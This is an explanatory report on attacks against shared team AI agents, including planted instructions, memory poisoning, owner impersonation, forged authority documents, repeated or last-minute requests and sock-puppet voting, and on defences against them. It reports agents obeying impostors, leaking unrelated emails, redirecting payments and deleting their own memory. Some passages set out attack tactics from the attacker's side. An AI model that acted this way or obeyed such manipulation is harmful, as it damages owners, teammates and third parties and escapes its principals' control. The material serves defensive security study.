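They report that most successful attacks reached four or more tasks. This is true for all four models combined, but largely because of Claude Sonnet 4. For the other three together, the share is 41%. The attack did worst with GPT-4.1-nano, which also completed the fewest ordinary tasks, so part of that model's apparent resistance may be an inability to carry out the attacker's plan.

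The attack also worked on two deployed agents, Continua and ElizaOS, which the researchers tested on their own Discord server with accounts they controlled. Continua put the attacker's link into another user's reminder. ElizaOS, which can send cryptocurrency, redirected another user's payment to the attacker's account. ElizaOS also shares memory across platforms, so an instruction given on Discord later redirected a payment that someone requested on X. The researchers shared their findings with the developers.

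All four models in *MURMUR* date from 2025, and no one seems to have published results from the same test on current models. Later studies of planted instructions suggest that newer models resist them better, but not reliably. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), attacks through an agent's memory succeeded 4% to 26% of the time with GPT-5.6-Luna, depending on which of five memory systems it used. The success rate was 19% with A-MEM, compared with 52% for the older GPT-5.4-mini, and 4% with Graphiti, compared with 51% for the older model.

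*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that leading agents remained vulnerable to instructions that take effect in a later request, even when they resisted attacks contained in a single request. It tested instructions stored in the conversation, in the agent's memory and in its skills, which are saved procedures for recurring tasks. Skills were the most vulnerable overall. Neither study is specifically about rival members of a group, but Ana's team would face the same weakness if Eli could edit the agent's booking procedure.

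A standing instruction can also cause trouble when nobody means any harm. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies unintentional contamination between users of a shared agent. If Ben asks for vegetarian restaurants and the agent saves this as a fact about the team, it may suggest vegetarian restaurants to Chloe too.

### Separating members' tasks

Patlan and colleagues tried a defence that limits the agent's input. When a user first writes, a small language model classifies the message as part of an existing task or the start of a new one. The agent then receives only the messages and tool results from that user's task group. With GPT-4.1, no attack succeeded in any of the three environments.

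The zero comes from a test in which the attacker and his victims were in different groups. Once the small model has sorted them correctly, the agent never receives the attacker's message while serving a victim. The defence does nothing against an attacker inside the victim's group. Ana's five colleagues are all planning the same trip, so they would form one task group, and Eli's instruction would reach Ana as before.

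Separation also deprives the agent of useful information. Task success fell from 81.3% to 66.7% in Slack, a difference of about three tasks in 21, and from 46.7% to 44.1% in Airline. In Workspace it rose from 72.0% to 75.1%. Patlan and colleagues attribute the losses to sorting errors that kept users from context they needed. An attacker could presumably cause such errors too, by describing his request as part of the victim's task. He could also open several accounts and place one in each group, and Patlan and colleagues acknowledge that their defence doesn't prevent this.

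A stricter version divides the agent's memory by member instead of by task. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with simulated users in which separate stores stopped the agent from revealing one user's entries to another. Checking who owned each entry before showing it to the model also worked. But a team wants its agent to share some entries. If Ana records that the team has chosen Lisbon, the agent has to use her note when Ben calls.

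The agent therefore needs a record of where each note came from. Attackers can launder an instruction, for instance by getting the agent to rewrite it until its source is no longer visible. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) cites a machine-checked proof that no defence is safe against laundering if it judges a note by its content or its chain of earlier versions. The system has to attach the origin when it first saves the note, in a form that later rewriting can't change. The proof also shows that a sufficient defence exists, in which a note has only the authority of the person it came from until independent confirmation gives it more.

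In Ana's team, Eli's instruction to book Oslo would then apply only to Eli's own requests, unless enough colleagues confirmed it. Dev's extra accounts could supply those confirming votes if the agent accepted them as colleagues. The origin label is also only as reliable as the system that writes it. Much of the misuse came back when So and colleagues wrote the requester's name on a login that belonged to someone else, so the name has to come from the platform's record of who was logged in, not from the text of a message.

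## How do impostors pass for the owner?

Access lists, ranked roles and origin labels work only if the agent can tell who is speaking. Under the owner-only rule, recognizing the owner is the team's only protection. If Dev can pass for Ana, he can get the agent to book Oslo just by asking, without extra votes or a planted instruction.

### What an agent can see of a speaker

An agent in a chat channel receives only the text of each message and whatever the chat software passes on about the account that sent it, and a member can fake most of this.

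| What the agent sees | Who controls it | Can Dev use it to pass for Ana? |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | Each member, at any time | Yes, by changing his own |
| Username or handle | Whoever registers it | Yes, if Ana gives hers up |
| Account number | The platform, which assigns it permanently | Only by taking over her account, or if software on the way fails to check it |
| Tone | The writer | Yes, her old messages show him how she writes |
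| Claimed role or approval | The writer | Yes |
| Documents | Whoever makes them | Yes |

The account number is the hardest to fake, but it helps only if the software passes it to the agent and the agent knows which number is Ana's.

Agents still give weight to names. In *ClawSafety* (2026), attackers' emails came from senders whose names matched colleagues in the agent's workspace, and the agent leaked all the planted secrets. When job titles replaced the colleagues' names, with the same instructions, leakage fell to 47.5%. The agent had checked only that the sender used a name it knew, although *ClawSafety* describes this as identity verification.

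A model may also act on a claim even after saying that it can't check it. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) reports that a model can correctly answer that it has no way to verify a user who claims to be its developer. But models behaved very differently when the user asked them to devise a way to check. One accepted the story and described its hidden settings and cloud servers, though it was running on a Windows computer. If Ana tells her agent to "verify the owner" without saying how, it may invent a test that proves nothing.

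### A borrowed display name

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of someone impersonating an agent's owner. They set up six OpenClaw agents on two Discord servers and gave them email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted command-line access to their own virtual machines. The agents could also rewrite their own operating instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

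One researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account number had stayed the same and refused again.

The researcher next opened a private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation there, so it couldn't check the researcher's old name or its own record of suspicious requests. It accepted the researcher as its owner, mainly because of the display name and tone. It went along with a request to shut down the system and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of dealings with people. The researcher then changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative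 access.

That last step gave the impostor lasting control after only a brief deception. If Dev did the same to Ana's agent, he could then change his display name back, and the agent might treat Ana as the outsider.

### Obeying people who aren't the owner

People often didn't have to impersonate the owner to get an agent to comply. Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the agents would follow instructions from people who didn't claim to own them. The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, listed, created and transferred files for a researcher without their owner's involvement. They complied with most requests that didn't look harmful, even those with no clear purpose.

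Ash gave away private information in a similar way. A researcher complained about a lost email, rejected the alternatives Ash suggested, accused it of breaching privacy and said time was running out. He then asked for a list of recent emails in a specific format. Ash returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to him, with senders and subjects. When he asked for the text of the emails, Ash sent him the text of nine that were unrelated to him.

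Impersonating the owner helps only when an agent refuses requests from other people. A low rate of successful impersonation might mean that the agent recognises its owner well, or that it obeys strangers so readily that nobody needs to pretend to be the owner.

Neither case shows how often these attacks work, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure rather than estimating rates, and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. Only Ash is reported to have accepted the false name, so the case is little evidence of how Claude Opus 4.6 would respond.

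The setup also made serious damage more likely. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored OpenClaw's security advice that its agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to an agent's channels. They also removed default restrictions on tools. An impostor might have fooled Ash under the default settings too, but could probably have done less damage.

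By July 2026, the advice had changed, and OpenClaw described group chats as a supported use for teams whose members trust each other. Before the argument about Lisbon, Ana's team would probably have said that its members did.

### Forged papers in a newsroom

Documents can give a member authority that his account doesn't have. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a three-week test of Claudius, the shop agent from Project Vend, in the newspaper's office. The test began in mid-November 2025. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and answered staff in a Slack channel that nearly 70 journalists could eventually access.

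Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. No such rule existed, but Claudius, which then ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cut all its prices to zero.

Anthropic replaced the earlier version of Claudius with one that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported to Seymour Cash, the AI manager. For a while, the new version rejected requests for lower prices. Then Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, showed it a PDF stating that the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun. She also supplied minutes of a board meeting that had never taken place. In them, a board of people from the Slack channel suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who accepted it after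 some discussion. Everything in the shop was free again, The Wall Street Journal reports.

Checking account numbers would not have stopped either trick, because Barry and Long were not pretending to be someone else. The agents needed a list of who could change prices and a way to find out whether the rule and the board existed. Consulting Cash was not an independent check, because Cash had learned of the board's decision from Claudius. As in the disputed vote over Cash's job, the agents accepted one person's word for what an absent group had decided.

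Anthropic and Andon Labs, the startup that built the shop, suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as messages filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's Logan Graham told The Wall Street Journal that the model had fewer guardrails than the models the company offers to Claude users. The journalists were trying to outwit Claudius for fun, so the test is better evidence that such tricks can work than of how well a normal deployment would resist them.

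*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested a simpler trick in a larger experiment, putting a false claim of authority into an agent's memory, worded as a routine notice from an institution. The results cover 45 models and were collected between June and August 2026, with at least 150 trials per condition. Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models never carried out the prohibited action in more than 2,400 trials. In a separate test of two models, claims at five increasing levels of authority all failed in 300 trials. However, blending the instruction into its context did get past the Anthropic models' resistance.

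Some other models broke their rules even when nobody made a false claim. GPT-4.1-nano did so in 82% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 62%, which limited how much a forged notice could raise the rate. When no rule prohibited the action, every model carried out a casual request. An agent's resistance to impostors therefore matters only if the agent has been told what members may not do.

### Access lists that matched names

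Ordinary code can also let an impostor in if it identifies people by name. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examined 470 security advisories about OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April 2026. An advisory publicly describes a flaw and usually its fix. Of these advisories, 119 concerned the software that receives messages from chat platforms. The researchers analysed the first 35 of those in detail and traced 13 to access lists that relied on names or other details a user can change.

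On Nextcloud Talk, a chat platform, OpenClaw accepted a sender if either their permanent account ID or their display name matched an entry on the owner's list of permitted senders. If an owner listed "alice", meaning one particular person, anyone could pass this check by changing their display name to "alice".

On Telegram, OpenClaw accepted usernames to identify people, but a username that one person gives up can be claimed by another. If a permitted member dropped his username, a stranger who claimed it could get his access without either of them intending it. OpenClaw's developers had written an automated test to confirm that people could get in by username. When they fixed the flaw, they changed the same test to confirm that people could not.

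Both fixes deleted the code that compared names and used only the permanent ID. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026) also describes a repair tool that tries to replace old usernames on the list with numeric IDs. The tool looks up the current holder of each username. If a name had already changed hands, the tool would presumably give the new holder permanent access, so an owner should check the list by hand.

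Fixing Telegram did not protect the other platforms. In March 2026, GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's Zalouser allowlist authorization matched mutable group names by default* (2026) reported that on Zalo, a messaging app, a group could gain access by copying the name of an approved group. In June, NVD's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) described the display-name flaw on Discord. In July, GitHub Advisory Database's *Slack allowFrom could bind to mutable display names* (2026) described it on Slack and rated it high severity. Updates have fixed the Discord and Slack flaws. The advisories describe what an attacker could do but report no actual attacks.

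Suwansathit and colleagues say the same mistake recurs across platforms because developers wrote the connection to each one separately, with no shared code for checking identity. They recommend one shared check that uses only permanent IDs assigned by the platform.

### Checking that the owner is the owner

The easiest remedy is to put Ana's account number in the agent's configuration. Shapira and colleagues suggest this for Discord, and it would have given Ash a number to compare with the sender's in the new private channel. But if the number is only in the model's instructions, the model has to apply it, and models don't do so reliably. An agent that can edit its own instructions can also replace the number at an impostor's request, so the number should be in a file that the agent can't change.

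Code outside the model can do the comparison more safely. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." It advises owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act and with which tools, and to assume that people can manipulate the model.

Under OpenClaw's *Slack access control*, display names never establish identity, and an owner who wants direct matching by name has to turn on a setting whose name includes the word "dangerously". If a message comes directly from Slack and passes a signature check, OpenClaw treats the sender's account number as verified. If it comes through a relay, OpenClaw can verify only which relay sent it, so it treats the sender's identity as only asserted and grants no administrator powers. It also rechecks an administrator's link and role before each privileged action,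 so Ana can remove a colleague's access while the agent is still working for him. Other developers also avoid names. For example, Nous Research has owners of its Hermes agent identify permitted people by Slack member ID.

Such checks would have helped in the newsroom if the price-setting tool had accepted changes only from listed accounts. Long's minutes might still have convinced Claudius, but Claudius could not have changed the prices. The checks would not help if Dev used forged papers to convince Ana herself, because the order would then come from her real account.

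Proof of identity can increase harm if the agent treats it as a reason to trust everything else. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested this with the identities of other AI agents rather than human owners. Proving that the displayed identities were genuine made them more credible, which raised the final harm in all three software setups tested. Forcing a check before the agent changed its workspace mostly helped. For Ana's team, this suggests checking each risky action rather than only confirming once that Ana is present.

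One such check is confirmation through a second channel. If someone on Discord asks for a new administrator to be appointed, the agent sends a question to Ana's phone and waits for her answer. The agent must take the phone number from its configuration, because an impostor could supply his own. This check catches someone who merely uses Ana's name, and also someone who has stolen her Discord account, unless he has her phone too. But if Ana receives ten questions a day, she may start approving them without reading them. The team should reserve this check for payments, deletions and changes of control, which include the worst of what the false Chris asked Ash to do.

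### Signed approvals

A digital signature can prove that an approval came from Ana even if someone else delivers it. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) separates passing on a message from authorising an action and carrying it out. An agent or person who forwards a claim that a reimbursement was approved may have no right to sign the approval or trigger the payment. A program checks the proof at the payment tool, so a convincing message isn't enough to release the money.

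*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that attaches a code to every message a user sends. In simplified notation, the code is

$$\sigma = \mathrm{HMAC}_{k_u}\big(u,\ s,\ H(m),\ r,\ t\big)$$

where $k_u$ is the user's secret key, $u$ identifies the user, $s$ identifies the session, $H(m)$ is a short fingerprint of the message, $r$ is a random number and $t$ is the time. HMAC is a standard method for combining these into a code that nobody can produce without the key. A program outside the model recomputes the code and rejects the message if it doesn't match. It also rejects messages whose time falls outside a window, 300 seconds by default, and messages that reuse a random number. Dev can write that Ana approved Oslo, but he can't produce her code. He can't copy an old message of hers and send it again either.

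The design fits a personal assistant better than a shared one. *aiAuthZ* ties each session to the first user who sends a verified message and rejects anyone else who writes in it. Ana's five-person team would need five sessions, or a different rule for shared ones. Each member would also need software that signs messages with their own key, which ordinary chat apps don't do. Because HMAC uses the same key to create and check a code, someone who stole the checking program's keys could sign as any member.

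A genuine signature can also approve the wrong thing. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) warns that a system may faithfully protect a list of requirements that was already incomplete when someone signed it. If the agent asks Ana to approve "the team trip" and she signs, Dev may be able to use her approval for a trip to Oslo. The approval needs to state the destination, dates and price, and the payment tool should compare them with the booking before it pays.

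### Stolen accounts, several platforms and an absent owner

All these remedies identify an account, a device or a key, not the person using it. If Dev sits down at Ana's unlocked laptop, his messages carry her account number, and her signature too if the laptop holds the key. Asking the account to confirm that it is Ana doesn't help, because Dev can simply say yes. The team can limit the damage by setting a spending cap that applies even to the owner and by delaying any change of administrator until the other members have had time to object.

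An agent on several platforms is harder to protect. Ana's Slack number doesn't identify her on Telegram, and Shapira and colleagues point out that some environments may offer no stable identity to check. Someone has to link her accounts, and if Dev can get his own Telegram account linked to her profile, he can pass for her without stealing her login. The team could have the agent accept the owner's commands on only one platform and treat messages from everywhere else as information.

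The owner may also be absent when the agent needs her. If Ana is on a long flight, an agent that waits for her may miss the last cheap fares to Lisbon, while one that accepts "Ana said I could decide" has no protection against a member who is lying. Ana can avoid both problems by naming a deputy before she leaves, giving the deputy's account number and the decisions the deputy may make. OpenClaw has a related rule for Slack. It accepts a bot's messages in a channel only if the owner has listed the bot for that channel or an owner is a member of it. However, an owner who is a member may not be reading the channel.

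The case is harder when an owner has lost her phone and passwords, because her messages then look just like an impostor's. Any exception that lets her back in through the chat could let Dev in too, so she has to prove her identity outside the chat, for example by gaining access to the machine that runs the agent. OpenClaw treats anyone who can change the configuration there as a trusted operator. Before Ana goes on leave or changes jobs, her team should therefore make sure a second person it trusts can access that machine.

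## Does asking again, or asking last, win?

A member who can't pass for the owner can still ask repeatedly under his own name. Suppose the agent refuses to book Oslo for Eli, then books it after a later message from him. The agent may follow whichever instruction is newest, it may have given in to pressure it first resisted, or its answers may vary by chance from one try to the next. These cases look much the same in the chat log but need different remedies.

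### Later over earlier

The tie-break in OpenAI's Model Spec can give Eli the trip he wants without any pressure or luck, because it favours the later of two instructions at the same level. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells the model to drop an instruction if one in a later message at the same level contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. This is sensible when both instructions come from the same person. If Ana asks for a hotel by the harbour and then for one near the station, she has changed her mind, and the agent should follow her later request.

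If Ana writes "Lisbon" and Eli then writes "Oslo", two people disagree. But because both write as users, the tie-break in favour of later instructions treats them like one person changing their mind. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which summarises the February 2025 version, explicit instructions took priority over implicit ones, and later instructions beat earlier ones only if that didn't settle the conflict. So a passing mention of Oslo might not have overridden an explicit request for Lisbon.

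Late speakers also have an advantage when a conversation grows too long for the model to process. OpenAI's software shortens such conversations in ChatGPT, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and users may not notice. If a shared agent handles its history this way, it could lose Monday's vote for Lisbon but keep Thursday's request for Oslo.

The tie-break probably survived the revision of October 2026, since Mowshowitz found the chain of command essentially the same. The revision also seems to add no rule for groups. The closest addition is a subsection on context, which Newsroom America reports covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions. In a team, the agent might read the earlier votes as evidence of what the team wants, or read Eli's message as the latest news about it. Mowshowitz quotes a more helpful passage,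 which tells the model not to treat its own prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision already made. An agent that applied this to a team would not book Oslo just because the discussion seemed to be heading there.

### What posting more often is worth

Suppose the agent follows the newest instruction and acts at a moment nobody can predict. If each member $i$ posts at random times, at an average rate of $\lambda_i$ messages an hour, the chance that the newest message is his equals his share of the messages:

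$$P_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

If all five members repeat their wish once an hour, each has a 20% chance of control. If Eli posts six times an hour and his four colleagues post once each, his six of the ten posts give him a 60% chance. Dev also wants Oslo, so the team has a 70% chance of going there, although three of the five members prefer Lisbon.

Each additional message gains Eli less than the one before. To reach 90% he would have to post 36 times an hour, and his colleagues would probably remove him from the channel first. He needs far fewer messages if he times them well. If he replies to each of his colleagues' four messages within a minute, theirs are the newest for at most four minutes in the hour, and he controls at least 56 minutes, or 93% of the time. Six messages sent within one minute are worth little more than one, because each replaces only his own previous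 message.

If an agent follows the newest instruction and members know when it will act, only the last message before then counts. Shapira and colleagues describe two ways OpenClaw agents start work on a schedule: a background check-in, every 30 minutes by default, and a job set for a particular time. If the team's agent followed the newest instruction at each check-in, Eli would need to send only one message, just before it. Once his colleagues noticed, they would wait too, and the trip would depend on whose connection was fastest. Online auctions with a fixed closing time have the same problem, because bidders wait until the final seconds.

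Many group agents act when a member calls them. The message that calls the agent is usually the newest, so Eli can win with a single post under the latest-instruction rule.

A team can keep the useful part of the tie-break by applying it to each person separately. Eli's newest message then replaces only his own earlier ones, and the authority rule decides among the five members' current wishes. Ana can still change her mind about the hotel, while Eli's six messages count once. This works only if the agent can identify who wrote each message, and Eli could still add wishes by using extra accounts.

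### When the earlier instruction wins

Models don't reliably follow the newest instruction. In experiments by Laddha and colleagues, models usually followed the first of two conflicting instructions when both were in one message. When the instructions were in separate messages, 16 of the 26 configurations favoured the later one, with a model counted twice if it was tested with reasoning on and off. All the Qwen 3 models favoured the later instruction, while OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were close to even, following the earlier one about 53% of the time. An instruction's position relative to the task also mattered. Laddha and colleagues used results from two-way conflicts to predict what models would do when three or five instructions clashed. Their predictions improved for every configuration when they accounted for whether an instruction came before or after the one that stated the task.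 If group chats work the same way, Eli's chances depend partly on whether he writes before or after the message that gives the agent its task.

That study never set two members of a group against each other. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, tested a different conflict, between two documents in one prompt. For each of 13 pairs of words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", she gave a small Google model, Gemma 4-e4b, one document recommending each word. She swapped both the order of the documents and the word that each recommended, so that the model's bias toward a particular word would cancel out.

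The model favoured the first document in all ten versions of the test. Putting a document first rather than second multiplied the odds that the model would favour it by 1.4 to 5.9, depending only on the wording. (Fitch reports these figures as log-odds; they are converted here.) The preference tended to be stronger when the two documents were identical except for the recommended word. When Fitch set order against a document's description of its source, such as an official guideline or a fresh team update, the description mattered about four times as much. If this carries over to chat messages, how Eli presents his request could matter more than when he sends it, but a test of one small model on 13 pairs of words is weak evidence for that.

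So asking last is an unreliable attack unless Eli knows how the chat software arranges messages and how the model reacts. He could find out by testing the agent on something trivial, such as two conflicting requests about the format of a summary. A team that has chosen the latest-instruction rule faces the same uncertainty, so it would do better to have ordinary code pick the newest instruction by its timestamp.

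### Wearing down a refusal

Yang and colleagues measured persistence in the access-control scenario of Muses-Bench. The agent guards information, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Only some of the simulated users are on the list. Depending on the version, the others simply ask, falsely claim authorisation, apply pressure or play a role. The conversation lasts up to ten rounds. A privacy score measures how well the agent keeps information from unlisted users, and a utility score measures how well it serves listed ones.

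Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 at the start to 91.1 at the end, while GPT-5.2's stayed at 100. The table shows six models, with all figures out of 100. The last column is the share of conversations in which an unauthorised person got protected information.

| Model | Privacy, first round | Privacy, last round | Utility, last round | Conversations with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
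| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.7 | 91.1 | 84.1 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.6 | 77.8 | 96.7 | 36.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 99.9 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.1 | 96.7 | 64.4 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.4 | 92.6 | 89.7 | 11.3 |

A test with a single question would have missed most of this, since every model scored at least 98 in the first round. GPT-5.2 kept a perfect record, but in 55% of its conversations it failed to serve someone who was entitled to an answer. A model can do well on both privacy and utility, as GLM-5.3 did with final scores of 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for utility.

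Yang and colleagues then tested four of the models with only one person in each conversation, either the attacker making the same kinds of attempt or an authorised user. This comparison uses its own scoring rule and, for some models, fewer conversations, so its figures differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Change in privacy, others present | Change in privacy, attacker alone | Utility, others present | Utility, authorised user alone |
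|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −20.2 | −6.6 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | −28.2 | 60.3 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.2 | −6.0 | 55.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | −2.6 | −10.6 | 89.6 | 98.8 |

The presence of legitimate users made Claude Sonnet 4.5 about three times as likely to leak under repeated requests, but made the other three models less likely to. Yang and colleagues suggest that legitimate users help a model keep to the policy, perhaps because their requests keep reminding it who may see what. But with other users present, GPT-5.2 also refused many people it should have served, so it may have resisted the attacker only because it was refusing more people in general. Alone with an authorised user, it was almost perfectly helpful, and alone with an attacker, it leaked in about a third of conversations.

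The best place to nag therefore depends on the model. Eli would do better to press an agent like GPT-5.2 in a private chat, and one like Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the team channel. Nobody seems to have run the comparison on Claude Sonnet 5, so it is unclear whether it shares Sonnet 4.5's weakness. The benchmark also tests how agents handle secrets rather than bookings.

### One concession after another

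In Shapira and colleagues' Discord experiment, persistence worked on a live agent named Ash. Natalie, a researcher who did not own Ash, gave it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash agreed, but later revealed that a secret existed. Natalie then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails and offered weaker fixes. She kept pushing, and Ash suggested resetting its entire email account.

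Ash kept looking for alternatives after she asked for the reset, then offered the reset again as the "nuclear" option. She approved it, Ash asked her to confirm, and she approved again. Ash reset the account and lost access to its mail, without properly verifying that the secret was gone. Checking twice was a sound precaution, but Ash checked with the person applying the pressure instead of Chris, who owned the system that the email account was part of.

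In another case, a researcher's escalating complaints drew one concession after another from an agent until its owner stepped in. Each concession probably made the next easier to get. Once an agent accepts that a complaint deserves a remedy, only its size is left to settle, and the person complaining decides when it is large enough. The agent needs a limit that it can't bargain away, such as a list of actions that only the owner can approve. It can't rely on the owner to notice in time, because the owner may be on a flight for several hours.

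### Trying until it works

Repetition can succeed even if it puts no pressure on the agent. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 5%, at least one of 20 tries succeeds with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. An agent that correctly refuses 19 requests out of 20 will therefore probably give in to someone who asks 20 times. The probability is the same if 20 members of a large server each ask once for the same forbidden thing, even if none of them is an attacker.

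The person asking has the advantage when the action is hard to undo. Eli succeeds if the agent pays for Oslo even once, so the others need it to refuse every time. If the action is reversible, such as changing a calendar entry, Ana can ask the agent to change it back.

Tries are roughly independent when each starts in a new conversation and the agent has no record of the others. Within one conversation, the model also reads its earlier refusals. These can make it more likely to refuse again, as when Ash refused the false Chris in the channel where it had already seen his account number. But the agent may instead give in gradually, in which case $p$ rises with every try and the formula gives too low a figure.

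The formula gives too high a figure when 5% is an average over very different requests. Suppose half of all forbidden requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. Twenty tries at a randomly chosen request then succeed with probability

$$\tfrac12\,(1 - 0.9^{20}) + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 \approx 44\%$$

In the extreme case, the agent always grants the same 5% of requests and always refuses the rest, so repeating a refused request gains nothing. A member would have to change the request instead.

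In the Muses-Bench results, privacy scores usually fell fastest in the first six rounds and then levelled off. That doesn't look like a fixed chance of a leak in each round. If the score counts each round's leaks separately, a fixed chance would have kept it flat from the start; if it counts every leak so far, a fixed chance of a few per cent or less would have lowered it almost steadily through all ten rounds. Some conversations were probably much easier to break than others, and most of the easy ones broke early.

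### Limits on each member

Limiting how many times a member can ask reduces the chance of winning by luck. If each request for Oslo has a 5% chance of success, Eli has a 14% chance of succeeding within three tries, compared with 64% within 20. The limit has to apply to the whole decision rather than each day, because three tries a day for 20 days make 60 tries, with a 95% chance of success. It also has to apply to each person rather than each account, because two sock puppets would give Eli nine tries and a 37% chance.

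Somebody must also decide what counts as asking again, because "Book Oslo", "hold two rooms in Oslo" and "what about somewhere in Norway?" may or may not be the same request. A model could judge this, but Eli could try to persuade it that his request is new. Code can avoid the problem by blocking the payment tool after the first attempt to use it for a trip the team has not chosen.

Limits on repeated requests do little to stop a member from winning by asking last, since that takes only one well-timed message. They also don't prevent the largest concessions if the agent makes them early.

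### Waiting periods

A waiting period works better against a member who tries to win by asking last. The agent announces what it is about to do, and pays a day later unless the decision under the authority rule has changed by then. Eli's message at eleven at night no longer decides the payment, because Ana can reply the next morning. A waiting period after each refusal also slows repeated requests. If a refused request can't be reconsidered for a week, 20 tries take more than four months.

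A fixed period creates a new deadline. If the newest instruction when the day ends still wins, members will wait until then to post. If every new instruction restarts the period, Eli can postpone Lisbon forever by posting once a day. A safer version lets members change their own votes until a set time and has code count them then, so it doesn't matter how often or in what order members post.

A one-day delay will sometimes cost a team money, since the cheap fares Eli mentions may really end at midnight. The team could limit the loss by letting the agent make free reservations immediately and delaying only nonrefundable payments.

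### A record of what the group has decided

Neither remedy lets the agent know that the team has already chosen Lisbon. The agent needs a record, stored outside the conversation, of the question, the options, who voted for what and how the team can reopen the matter. If it checks this record before paying, it can refuse Oslo no matter how recently or often Eli has asked for it.

It matters who can write to the record. *SpeakerMem-R1* describes a memory system for group chats in which part of the memory belongs to the group rather than to any speaker. The model that writes the memory is told to store group decisions, such as "we will go with X", under the group's name, with the speaker as the source. This is a reasonable way to remember a conversation, and the system also keeps the original message. But if an agent treated such entries as binding, Eli could create a group decision by writing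 "we will go with Oslo". For decisions that authorise spending, code should write the entry after a completed vote.

The agent also has to consult the record. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) studied simulated users who each had their own agent and shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. Blocking the agents from placing an order until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than running the task again. Although these agents were not shared, the same kind of block could stop a shared agent from paying before it has read the team's decision.

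How well the record protects a decision depends on who can reopen it. If any member can, Eli can do so every day. If all five must agree, the team may be stuck with a mistake. *Robert's Rules of Order*, a widely used American manual for meetings, offers a compromise: only someone who voted with the winning side may move to reconsider. Under that rule, Dev and Eli could not reopen the vote for Lisbon. They would have to persuade Ana, Ben or Chloe to make the motion, which is an honest way to change the outcome.

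### Honest people also ask again

All these remedies make it harder to correct a mistake. Ben may discover that the hotel in Lisbon has closed, or Chloe may notice that the agent has the wrong week. To the agent, both would look like Eli, because they too would be contradicting a settled decision at the last minute.

The agent can also refuse by mistake. When GPT-5.2 refuses to give salary figures to an HR director who is entitled to them, she will naturally ask again, and GPT-5.2's utility score did rise by 3.5 points between the first round and the last. A strict limit on repeat requests would lock her out because of the agent's error. When a member reaches the limit, the agent should therefore pass the question to someone who can check it, such as the owner.

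A team can also treat new facts differently from new wishes. Any member could pause a payment by reporting a problem, but changing the destination would require the agreed procedure. Ben's news about the hotel would then stop the booking in time. Dev, who may prefer staying at home to going to Lisbon, could also stop it with a false report, so the pause should end after a day unless another member confirms the problem.

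## Which attack pays under which rule?

When a team changes its authority rule, it also changes which attack it should worry about. Dev has no reason to open extra accounts if the agent obeys only Ana, and no reason to pose as Ana if the agent obeys whoever calls it.

### A test for whether an attack pays

An attack pays when

$$p\,G > E + q\,L$$

Here $p$ is how much the attack raises the member's chance of getting his way, and $G$ is what getting his way is worth to him. $E$ is the money and effort the attack takes, $q$ is the chance that the others catch him, and $L$ is what he would lose if caught. The test leaves out conscience, which stops most people before they weigh the gains and losses.

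The rule determines $p$ and much of $E$. Suppose Oslo is worth 500 dollars more to Dev than Lisbon, two extra accounts cost him ten dollars, and being caught would lose him trust he values at 2,000 dollars. Under majority rule, the two accounts raise Oslo's chance from 0% to 100%, so the attack pays if the risk of being caught is below 24.5%. In the lottery, the same accounts raise Oslo's chance from 40% to 57%. That increase is worth about 86 dollars to Dev, so the attack pays only if the risk is below 3.8%. Under owner only, $p$ is zero, so any money he spends on accounts is wasted.

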